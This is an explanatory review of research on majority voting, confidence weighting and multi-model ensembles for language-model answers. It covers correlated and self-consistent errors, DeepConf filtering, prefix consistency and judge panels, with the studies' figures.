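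On MATH-500, voting removed about the same share of Qwen3-8B's errors with reasoning on as with it off, although more coinciding errors should make voting less useful. An eight-run vote raised accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off, removing 32% of the errors, and from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on, removing 31%. The gain was smaller with reasoning on, 1.6 points against 5.0, because there were only a third as many errors to remove. Across all eight models in the study, including models from Google and the Allen Institute for AI, voting removed an average of 25% of errors on this test in both the reasoning and non-reasoning groups.

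Reasoning has two effects on voting that roughly cancel out. It makes errors coincide, which hurts the vote on questions at risk, but it also reduces the share of such questions from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On the other questions the model is mostly right, so voting can remove occasional errors even if they are all identical. In Althoubi's data, voting almost never gave a wrong answer to a question that the model mostly got right.

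There is weaker evidence that repeating the same error makes voting less accurate on the questions at risk, which a model answered correctly in at least one run but in fewer than half. On these questions, the vote picked the correct answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance. On the four tests other than MATH-500, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'. So reasoning models can still benefit from a vote, even though their remaining errors are more likely to be the same.

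### Errors repeated in every run

The extreme case is a wrong answer that comes up in every run. Tan, Sun and colleagues call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They compared a model's greedy answer with 15 sampled answers, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 were wrong and meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion weights, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

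Checking whether the runs disagree won't reveal an error that every run repeats. Tan and colleagues tested a detector based on semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. They scored detectors by how often they rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The low score is almost inevitable, because semantic entropy rates answers with no variation as the least suspicious.

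Methods that don't rely on variation also did worse on self-consistent errors. For example, a small classifier trained on the model's internal signals scored 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors therefore resemble correct answers in the model's internal signals as well as in its votes. Tan and colleagues suggest the cause may be common misconceptions in the training data or biases introduced by later training.

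### Does agreement mean the answer is right?

Agreement between runs is a useful sign of correctness, but how far to trust it depends on how often the model is right. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They asked each question in its original form and in sets of three altered versions, for example with reworded text or reordered options. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1 and treated 0.8 or more as high.

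| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong about six times as often as consistent ones. Keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but they would still include 60% of all the errors, because nearly 90% of all answers were consistent. In 78% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Altering the question probably adds variation, so plain repeated runs might agree on wrong answers even more often.

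Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence of a correct answer on questions that the model often gets wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 runs that 53 graduate students had collected for a course. The students ran three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond and AIME, 50 times per question. Agreement was weakly correlated with correctness in every setting, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. A correlation of 1 would mean that more agreement always came with more correct answers.

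On 77% of GPQA cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The larger model was therefore more consistent but not more accurate. Among mini's high-agreement answers, the error rate fell from 39% to 28% when the prompt asked for a chain of thought.

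These figures need some caution because the students wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding also suspects that a few GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. But a repeat on 48 questions with known model versions found the same pattern: GPT-4.1's runs agreed with each other more than mini's did at equal accuracy. Many of the errors also recurred across students. For 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer, meaning that agreement was high but at most 30% of runs were right.

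Ding also ran a smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models, with only ten runs per question, and got similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, the error rate among high-agreement answers was 20%.

Runs on multiple-choice tests agree partly for reasons unrelated to the content of the answers. Ding reordered the options on 48 GPQA questions and ran two of the models again, 50 times per ordering. The content of the most common answer stayed the same across the orderings on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models picked option D only about 15% of the time, whatever its content, while an even spread would be 25%.

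Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after the reordering, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although 48 questions are too few to rule out chance. If every run shows the options in the same order, the vote keeps any preference the model has for a position, and high agreement may mean only that the model tends to pick B. Reordering the options between runs is an easy way to check for this.

### Can agreement show when not to vote?

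Agreement among runs might identify the questions on which voting will backfire. Bahuguna tested this with a gate, a rule that decides how many runs to use on each question. The gate ran the model eight times and returned any answer that at least six runs gave. Otherwise, it held a 64-run vote.

The gate scored 36.8% with Qwen and 31.2% with Llama, almost exactly the same as always using 64 votes. It used fewer runs, averaging about 40 per question with Qwen and 46 with Llama, but it didn't prevent backfire. Other settings of the gate did no better.

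Bahuguna considers this failure unexplained and points to the relationship between agreement and accuracy. The table groups the questions by the share of runs that gave the most common answer and shows how often that answer was right.

| Share of runs that agreed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 19 of 56 (34%) | 24 of 79 (30%) |
| 50% to 75% | 23 of 83 (28%) | 28 of 84 (33%) |
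| 75% or more | 31 of 59 (53%) | 10 of 35 (29%) |

Bahuguna argues that calling the models overconfident names the problem but doesn't explain why Llama's most unanimous answers were less accurate than its least unanimous ones.

Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates a model's errors on the same answers, so agreement no longer separates errors from correct answers. But this can't explain Bahuguna's result, because neither of Bahuguna's models is a reasoning model. Althoubi's own data also show that agreement works with reasoning off. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B's agreement ranked right answers above wrong ones about 74% of the time with reasoning on and with it off. Across all the tests, agreement was a slightly better guide to correctness with reasoning off.

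The gate's design explains much of the failure. Both of its branches return the model's most common answer, one from eight runs and the other from 64. If six of eight runs agree on an answer, a 64-run vote will usually choose the same one, whether or not it is right. So the gate could save runs, but it could rarely change the answer. To avoid backfire, it would have had to return a single run's answer when the vote was likely to be wrong. Even then, a single run was right only about one time in six on Qwen's backfire questions.

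Ten of Llama's 35 most unanimous answers were right, and 11 would have been right if they had been as accurate as its least unanimous ones. A difference of one answer is too small to be a real reversal, so Llama's accuracy appears unrelated to how unanimous its answers were, as one would expect from a model that is mostly guessing.

Althoubi's formula assumes that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses evenly among the options. If the model is right in a share a of runs and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows the answer to a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions. For Llama, with a = 0.273 and c = 0.25, K is only 3%. Nearly all of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and nothing in its output could distinguish them from unlucky ones. Even a perfect signal would rank right answers above wrong ones only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

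For Qwen, agreement did help predict whether an answer was right. Its most unanimous answers were right 53% of the time, and the rest 30%. A better use of agreement would be to do something different when it is low, such as asking a person. Neither paper explains why a model that can't answer a question correctly so often gives the same wrong answer.

Bahuguna's other gate used the model's uncertainty about each token it wrote, averaged over the whole run. It also scored about the same as taking a fixed number of votes, and here the cause is clear. Only one of the roughly 600 tokens in a run was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

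Looking only at the answer token didn't solve the problem. Bahuguna took the Qwen runs that disagreed with the model's most common answer and compared the probability of each run's chosen option with that of the alternatives. In the median case, the chosen option was at least 780 million times as likely as any other. The reasoning had apparently fixed the choice before the model wrote its answer, and minority runs were just as certain as majority runs. Correct runs were slightly more certain than wrong ones across different questions, but there was no detectable difference between runs on the same question. This fits with Althoubi's finding that confidence-weighted voting showed no significant gain over a plain vote in any of 280 tests.

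Running the same model a few more times rarely corrects a wrong vote either. Ma and Zhang added eight runs to their original 16 and replaced the winning answer only if enough of the new runs agreed on a different one. Requiring five or six of them to agree changed few results, and requiring seven or eight changed none. When the original vote was wrong, the new runs usually didn't agree on any answer.

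Asking the same model to solve the problem by writing a program worked better. When at least six of eight programs produced the same new answer, replacing the voted answer with it corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases, about an eighth of the vote's errors, and made no correct answers wrong. Lowering the threshold to five programs corrected 2.8 errors per 100 cases but made 0.7 correct answers wrong.

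## Does weighting votes by confidence help?

Weighting each run's vote by a confidence score rarely changes the winning answer. Keeping only the most confident runs changes it more often, and on mathematics contests this has helped more often than it has hurt. Both methods can work only if correct runs tend to score higher than incorrect runs on the same question, but with some models correct runs tend to score lower.

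### The best weights for voters of known accuracy

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 which weights make a yes/no vote most accurate, and Grofman, Owen and Feld gave the same result in 1983. Suppose the voters make mistakes independently, voter i is right with a known probability pᵢ, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each vote should then have the weight

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

and the side with the larger total wins. The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds that the voter is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn that multiplication into adding up votes.

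If one strong voter is right 90% of the time and two weak voters are each right 70% of the time, their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. When the strong voter answers "yes" and both weak voters answer "no", "yes" wins by 2.20 to 1.69. An equal vote would return "no", but "yes" is right in 62% of these cases. Overall, the weighted vote is right 90% of the time and the equal vote 86.8%. If a third weak voter also answered "no", the weight for "no" would rise to 2.54 and "no" would win.

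If the probabilities themselves were used as weights, the weak side would still win, by 1.4 to 0.9, as it does in an equal vote. A weighted vote therefore needs scores that are on the right scale as well as in the right order.

A yes/no voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight. With m possible answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, a voter who is right with probability p gets a weight of log[(m − 1)p/(1 − p)]. A voter who is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41 on a yes/no question but 0.69 on a question with four options.

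Runs of one model on one question all have the same success rate, so without further information equal weights are best. A confidence score helps only if it separates the right runs from the wrong ones on that question. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, a score of 0.9 for every run on easy questions and 0.5 for every run on hard ones is perfectly calibrated. But it gives all runs on the same question equal weight, so the vote doesn't change.

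In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025) reported that the best-calibrated confidence score they tested improved the vote least. They also reported that a weighted vote needed over 40% fewer runs on average to match a plain vote. Such a reduction in runs can correspond to a very small gain in accuracy, because accuracy rises slowly after the first few runs.

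### Where a confidence score comes from

A program can score a run by how concentrated the model's token probabilities were. This takes almost no extra computation, but some commercial services don't provide the probabilities.

A program can also prompt the model for its confidence in an answer, as a number from 0 to 100. Another method, called P(True), asks the model whether the answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to the word "True". Both methods need an extra request but no second attempt at the problem.

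A third method cuts a run off partway, has the model finish it again, and checks whether it reaches the same answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) introduced this test, which needs no token probabilities but takes more computing.

### How DeepConf scores and filters runs

The best-known method based on token probabilities is DeepConf, from Fu and colleagues. It works as follows:

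1. For each token, take the 20 most probable candidates and average the negative logarithms of their probabilities. The result is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others are then very unlikely. With only three candidates, at 98%, 1% and 1%, the score would be 3.1. At 40%, 30% and 30%, it would be 1.1.
2. Average these token scores over a sliding group of 2,048 consecutive tokens.
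3. Reduce the run to one score, such as its weakest group, the average of its weakest 10% of groups, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens, called the tail.
4. Keep only the top 10% or top 90% of runs by this score.
5. Hold a confidence-weighted vote among the remaining runs.

The groups are used because an average over a long run can hide a short breakdown. Suppose one run has nine stretches that score 18 and one that scores 12, while another scores 17 throughout. The first run has the higher average, 17.4, despite its much weaker stretch. Fu and colleagues noticed that confidence dropped sharply where a model repeatedly wrote words such as "wait" and "however", and that mistakes often followed.

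DeepConf can also stop low-confidence runs before they finish. It first completes 16 runs, scores each by its least confident group, and sets a cutoff that keeps the top 10% or 90% of them. It ends any later run as soon as a group's confidence falls below the cutoff, and starts no more runs once the leading answer has 95% of the total weight.

With a limit of 512 runs and the top-10% setting, this method used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote on the four contests. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose, although Qwen3-8B fell from 82.5% to 78.1% on AIME 2025. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, ending weak runs cut the total from 200 million tokens to 140 million, and stopping once the runs agreed cut it further to 66 million. A plain vote could also stop once the runs agree.

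### Weighting alone barely changes the result

Fu and colleagues compared the scores on 23 combinations of model and test, with 512 runs per question. A plain vote averaged 83.0% accuracy, and the table shows the average for each alternative.

| Score | Weighting only | Top 90% kept | Top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole run | 83.0% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| Weakest group | 83.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
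| Weakest 10% of groups | 83.0% | 82.6% | 84.0% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| First 10% of the run | 83.0% | 82.9% | 81.9% |

Weighting without filtering added at most 0.2 points. Confidence scores differ too little between runs to overcome a clear gap in votes. For example, DeepConf's published code uses a default cutoff of 17. If right runs score just above that, at 18, and wrong runs just below, at 16, the right answer wins only if it has at least 89% as many votes as the leading wrong answer. With 40 votes against 60, it loses 720 to 960.

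Filtering by confidence can reverse that result. Suppose we keep only the 10 most confident of the 100 runs, and they include 6 of the 40 right runs and 4 of the 60 wrong ones. The right answer then wins. But if the wrong runs are the more confident ones, the same filter can make a correct vote wrong.

Keeping the top 10% of runs by tail score raised accuracy in 16 of the 23 combinations, lowered it in 6 and left one unchanged. On HMMT 2025, DeepSeek-8B rose from 69.6% to 83.9%, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. Qwen3-8B fell from 82.6% to 75.7% on AIME 2025. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to models that are confidently wrong. They recommend keeping 90% of runs when avoiding losses matters most, though that setting hardly differs from a plain vote.

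One model, DeepSeek-8B, also accounts for about four fifths of the total improvement from the tail filter. The other four models gained about 0.4 points on average, over 18 combinations.

The paper's headline result is 99.9% on AIME 2025, which GPT-OSS-120B reached using only the top 10% of runs by tail score. The plain vote scored 97.0%, so filtering brought a gain of about one problem out of 30.

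### A second test, and a way to reduce the effect of vote counts

In *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, another group (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepConf's published code with four models on the same four contests, again with 512 runs per problem. A plain vote averaged 69.2%, and keeping only the top 10% of runs by tail score raised this to 72.9%. Filtering improved the result in 9 of the 16 model-contest pairs, made no difference in 6 and lowered it in one. Each model improved on at least one contest, which makes it less likely that filtering works only for DeepSeek-8B.

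They also noticed that confidence tended to rise more between the start and end of right runs than of wrong ones. Their own method therefore adds this rise to a run's score:

run score = average confidence + β × (confidence in the last 10% − confidence in the first 10%)

The factor β makes the rise about as important as the average. It was 10 for two models and 3 for the others. These values were estimated from questions with known answers on one contest, then applied to the other three.

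The method then multiplies the average score of the runs that chose an answer by the square root of the number of those runs, so that vote counts matter less. A lead of 64 votes to 36 becomes 8 to 6, so the smaller group wins if its average score is more than about 1.33 times as high as the larger group's, compared with 1.78 times without the square root.

This method averaged 74.6% and got 26 more correct answers than the plain vote across 480 model-problem pairs. Removing the square root lowered the score to 72.9%, and removing the rise in confidence lowered it to 70.0%, so the rise mattered more. Wang, Liu and colleagues left out Qwen3 models because they expected Qwen3's training to disrupt the pattern.

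In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) proved that weighted voting can keep failing however many runs it uses, even if the score measures the quality of every answer exactly. This happens when a common answer is partly right. If the best answer scores 1 and appears in 20% of runs, and a mediocre one scores 0.5 and appears in 80%, the mediocre answer wins by 0.4 to 0.2. The paper's alternative discards answers that appear too rarely, then picks the highest-scoring answer that remains. They proved that if there are enough runs to begin with, its accuracy doesn't fall as more are added.

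### 280 comparisons without a significant gain

Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on the eight models and five tests from the study of reasoning modes, again with eight runs per question, and reached a more negative conclusion. Six methods each used one type of signal, such as token probabilities, run length or agreement between runs. The seventh combined all six, with weights fitted on MATH-500. None of the 280 comparisons with a plain vote showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons.

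The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases. In the other 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Even if the plain vote was right in all the remaining cases, weighting would still have given 127 more correct answers out of 65,576, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. No test had more than 500 questions, which is too few to detect so small a gain, so the data are consistent with a slight benefit.

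Most of the apparent conflict with the DeepConf results disappears when weighting and filtering are separated. Althoubi tested only weighting, and acknowledges that filtering was outside the study. Both studies found at most small gains from weighting. It added 0.0 to 0.2 points with 512 runs in DeepConf, and an average of 0.6 points on AIME and 0.15 on MATH-500 with eight runs in Althoubi's study.

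The number of runs may explain part of the remaining difference. The top 10% of 512 runs is 51 runs, enough for a vote, but the top 10% of eight is less than one, so filtering means using only the most confident run. A small number of runs doesn't rule out a gain, though, since Wang, Liu and colleagues found that their method beat the plain vote at every size from 8 to 256 runs.

The choice of tests can't explain why weighting did so little, because weighting also failed to help on the contests where filtering worked. The choice may affect how much filtering helps, though. With the tail score, keeping the top 10% of runs changed accuracy on GPQA Diamond by only 0.3 to 1.9 points, but on HMMT the change ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 14. None of these studies tested a DeepConf filter on MATH-500 or MMLU-Pro, so its value on more ordinary questions is unknown.

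Althoubi's other results show that a score that works in one setting may fail in another. After allowing for the other signals, a higher probability for the answer itself was associated with right answers when Qwen3-8B's reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Combining six signals ranked answers slightly better overall, but did no better than agreement alone on the four tests not used for fitting.

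Run length also shows the difference between ranking questions and ranking runs. On open-ended mathematics, shorter runs were much more likely to be right, largely because easy problems need less text. But a vote compares runs on the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems don't help it. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" also seemed to identify errors, with a score of 0.81 (0.5 is chance) for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The score fell to 0.47 after Althoubi removed the effect of length.

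### Checking whether an answer comes back

Prefix consistency keeps the first 75% of the text from an ordinary run, has the model write the rest again, and compares the two final answers. If they match, that answer gets a full vote. If they differ, each gets a smaller vote, an eighth in the most strongly weighted version. The second answer can therefore win even if no original run gave it. Repeating the last quarter means generating about 25% more text per run.

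The test works because right answers come back more often than wrong ones. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science problems, right answers came back 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. Right answers came back more often in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark that Iwase and colleagues tried, although in one the gap was only 7 percentage points.

They also proved when this can rescue a vote on a yes/no question. Let π be the model's success rate, and let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. If the two answers in a pair differ, one is right and one is wrong, so their votes cancel. A share π × r_C of the pairs are right twice, and a share (1 − π) × r_W are wrong twice. With unlimited runs, the right answer therefore wins if

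π > r_W/(r_C + r_W)

With the rates above, this threshold is a success rate of about 25%, whereas a plain vote needs more than 50%. At a success rate of 30%, 19.8% of pairs would be right twice and 15.6% wrong twice. The real threshold would be higher on hard questions, because the model repeated right answers less often on questions it usually got wrong.

Iwase and colleagues compared signals by the probability that a right run outscores a wrong run on the same question. A random signal would again score 0.5. The table summarises their 20 combinations of five models and four tests.

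| Signal | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix consistency | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| DeepConf, tail score | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| P(True) | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Average token confidence | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

Prefix consistency was the best signal in 15 of the 20 cases. Ministral3-14B had the four lowest tail scores, with values between 0.35 and 0.42 on every test. Its wrong runs tended to be more confident than its right ones, so keeping the most confident runs would favour errors. Before filtering runs by confidence, it helps to check on questions with known answers that right runs score higher than wrong ones.

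Prefix consistency, the better signal, mainly saves computation. Iwase and colleagues set a target close to the best accuracy of a large plain vote and counted the tokens each method needed to reach it. Prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than the plain vote, and at best 21 times fewer, even counting the rewritten endings. It saved no tokens for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where a single run was already right 90% of the time and the plain vote levelled off at 97%.

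Signals from inside the network have not clearly beaten vote counting either. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, recorded which units became active during each of 64 runs, then chose the run whose pattern was most like those of its nearest neighbours. With a small Qwen3 reasoning model, this scored 85.0% on two years of AIME and 68.7% on GPQA, against 86.7% and 68.2% for a plain vote. Unlike voting, the method doesn't need answers that a program can compare.

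### Training a model to give usable confidence

Developers can train a model to produce a confidence signal instead of searching for one in a finished model. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) paused a model at several points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately, several times. They used the share of correct answers to measure how promising the reasoning was at each point, and trained a small network to predict this share from the model's internal signals. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and for a wide gap between the predictions at promising and unpromising points.

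They compared this with two other ways of training the same 7-billion-weight model. The table shows average accuracy across their tests, with each run limited to about 8,000 tokens.

| What the training rewarded | One run | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers and a wide confidence gap | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Correct answers only | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| Correct answers and accurate stated confidence | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% |

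Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy by 1.5 points for the first model and 0.4 for the second, although single runs of the two models were about equally accurate. For the third, weighting by stated confidence lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. That model's stated confidence stayed within a narrow range, so it did little to distinguish between runs. Even for the first model, which gained the most from weighting, the plain vote accounted for 10.6 of the 12.1 points gained over a single run.

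### Choosing the most confident protein structure

Confidence can matter much more when there are no matching answers to count. AlphaFold 3, a neural network, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other molecules. It starts from random positions and refines them, so different random seeds almost never produce identical structures, which rules out a vote. The network also estimates how accurate each structure is, and users normally keep the one with the highest estimate.

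Abramson, Adler and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) ranked predicted structures of antibodies attached to their targets by the estimated accuracy of the surface where the two molecules meet. The top-ranked structure kept improving as they increased the number of seeds from 5 to 1,000. They didn't see as large a gain for other types of molecule. Each seed normally produces five structures, but using only one per seed made no significant difference, so the improvement came from the additional seeds.

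Keeping one prediction out of 1,000 is a far stricter filter than DeepConf's top 10%. It works for antibodies because good structures are rare among the predictions and the network's confidence estimates tend to rank them near the top.

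## Are runs of different models better than repeated runs of one?

Different models usually agree with each other less often than repeated runs of one model do, but mixing models also adds weaker ones to the vote. A mixture works best when its models are about equally accurate and get different questions wrong. In several large tests, the best single model matched or beat the group.

### How a mixture can beat both of its models

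Suppose two models each answer a question correctly in 30% of runs. Model A gives the wrong answer 12 in 40% of runs, and model B gives the wrong answer 15 in 40%. With enough runs, voting among runs of either model alone gives that model's most common wrong answer. If half of the runs come from each model, the correct answer gets 30% of the votes and the two wrong answers get 20% each, so the correct answer wins. If both models gave 12 in 40% of runs, 12 would still get 40% of the mixed vote and win.

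Adding a weaker model can also make a vote worse. If a strong model gives the right answer in 55% of runs and one wrong answer in 45%, a majority vote over many of its runs will almost always be right. If a weak model gives the right answer in only 20% of runs and the same wrong answer in 80%, an equal mixture of the two gives the right answer an average of 37.5% of the votes, so a majority vote over many runs will almost always be wrong.

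Any gain from using different models has to come from the vote. A single run of a randomly chosen model is right as often as the models are on average, so if only one run is possible, it is better to use the best model.

Different models can fail on the same questions for two reasons. Some questions are harder, so every model is less likely to get them right. Models can also share a particular mistake, such as a common misconception in their training data, which makes them fail together more often than they would from difficulty alone.

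### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would be as informative as a given set of correlated ones. It depends on r, the average correlation between two voters' errors, where each voter scores 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 otherwise. Two models that are each wrong on 20% of questions would both be wrong on 4% if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 12%, then r = (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

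Averaging n independent votes divides their variance by n. Correlation makes the variance of the average 1 + (n − 1)r times as large, so n votes are worth

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of votes is n when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. As n grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/r. If nine votes have an effective number of two, then 1 + 8r = 4.5, so r is about 0.44 and the ceiling is about 2.3. Adding thousands of voters with the same correlation would raise the effective number by less than a third of a vote.

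The formula also applies to repeated runs of one model. In Liu's yes/no tests, Llama 3.1-8B's runs at low temperature had a correlation of 88%, so five runs were worth only 1.1 independent votes.

Voting can be accurate even when the ceiling is low. Suppose several models answer a set of yes/no questions, and each has a 95% chance of being right on any question in the easier half and a 55% chance in the harder half. Their errors cluster on the harder questions, which makes r about 0.21 and the ceiling about 4.7 votes. But a large enough vote would get every question right, because each model is more likely to be right than wrong on all of them.

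Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula for the error that remains when this happens. In their model, each verdict depends partly on an influence common to all the voters and partly on chance. If each voter is right with probability p and the common influence has strength ρ, between 0 and 1, an unlimited majority vote is still wrong with probability

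Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve, as in randomized smoothing. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this gives about 14%, compared with 20% for a single voter. On some questions the common influence pushes most voters to the wrong side, and more votes can't bring them back.

Li and Hai estimated ρ from 174,384 verdicts by 28 language models. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution or a program was correct, and whether an answer was true. For models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.37. For repeated runs of one model at temperature 0.7, the median ρ was 1.00, and a vote over three such runs gained almost nothing.

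On short verdicts like these, combining different models therefore helps much more than combining repeated runs of one, if the models are similarly accurate. Models that write out long solutions vary more from run to run, which is why repeated runs of one model helped so much on contest mathematics.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Developers often use panels of models to grade other models' answers, hoping that judges from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks. On MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses, and on RewardBench, between two replies to a prompt. For the first three benchmarks, the correct label was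 the one that most of 100 human annotators chose.

Kohli also simulated nine judges that voted independently. Each had the error rates of one real judge, measured separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot.

| Benchmark | Correlation r | Effective votes | Nine-judge vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
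| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The real panel scored 7 to 22 points below the simulated one. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, and scored 2.5 to 6.5 points below its best member on the other three benchmarks. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent.

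Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI to shared difficulty, or 13.5% with ten difficulty levels instead of three. The rest would come from shared mistakes. But human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard, so difficulty may explain more. Some of the "mistakes" are also debatable, since 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. RewardBench has fixed labels, and the shortfall there was smaller, though the correlation was the highest of the four.

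Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs of judges from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each company, the remaining seven were together worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine were worth.

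A panel can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it scored 3.7 points below the panel. Finding the best judge for a task requires items with known answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern among more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A mixture of the strongest models therefore tends to combine models that make similar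 mistakes.

### Fifteen models against the best one

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% alone, answering 19 more questions correctly than the vote did. Three other models also beat the vote.

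The vote was much more accurate than the 15 models were on average (74.6%). Voting was better than picking one of the models at random, but worse than testing them first and picking the best.

Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unequal accuracy must also have contributed, since the ten weakest models scored below 80% and had two thirds of the votes.

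They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively have the answers but voting can't recover them. The figure doesn't support this, because with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions.

Open-ended questions show the limits of a group of models better than multiple-choice questions do. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often all 67 models it tested were wrong on the same question. If every model fails on the same 10% of questions, no method that picks one of their answers can score above 90%. This share was above zero on open-ended mathematics and code, and close to zero on multiple-choice tests. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it was close to zero with the options shown and above zero without them. Estimates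 of the share based on correlations between pairs of models were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, so measuring pairs isn't enough to find the maximum score.

### A mixture that beat its best member

Komiyama and colleagues report gains from mixing models on open-answer math problems. On AIME 2025, a vote over unlimited runs scored 90.0% (27 of 30 problems) with GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% with Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B, while a mixture of the two scored 93.3% (28 problems).

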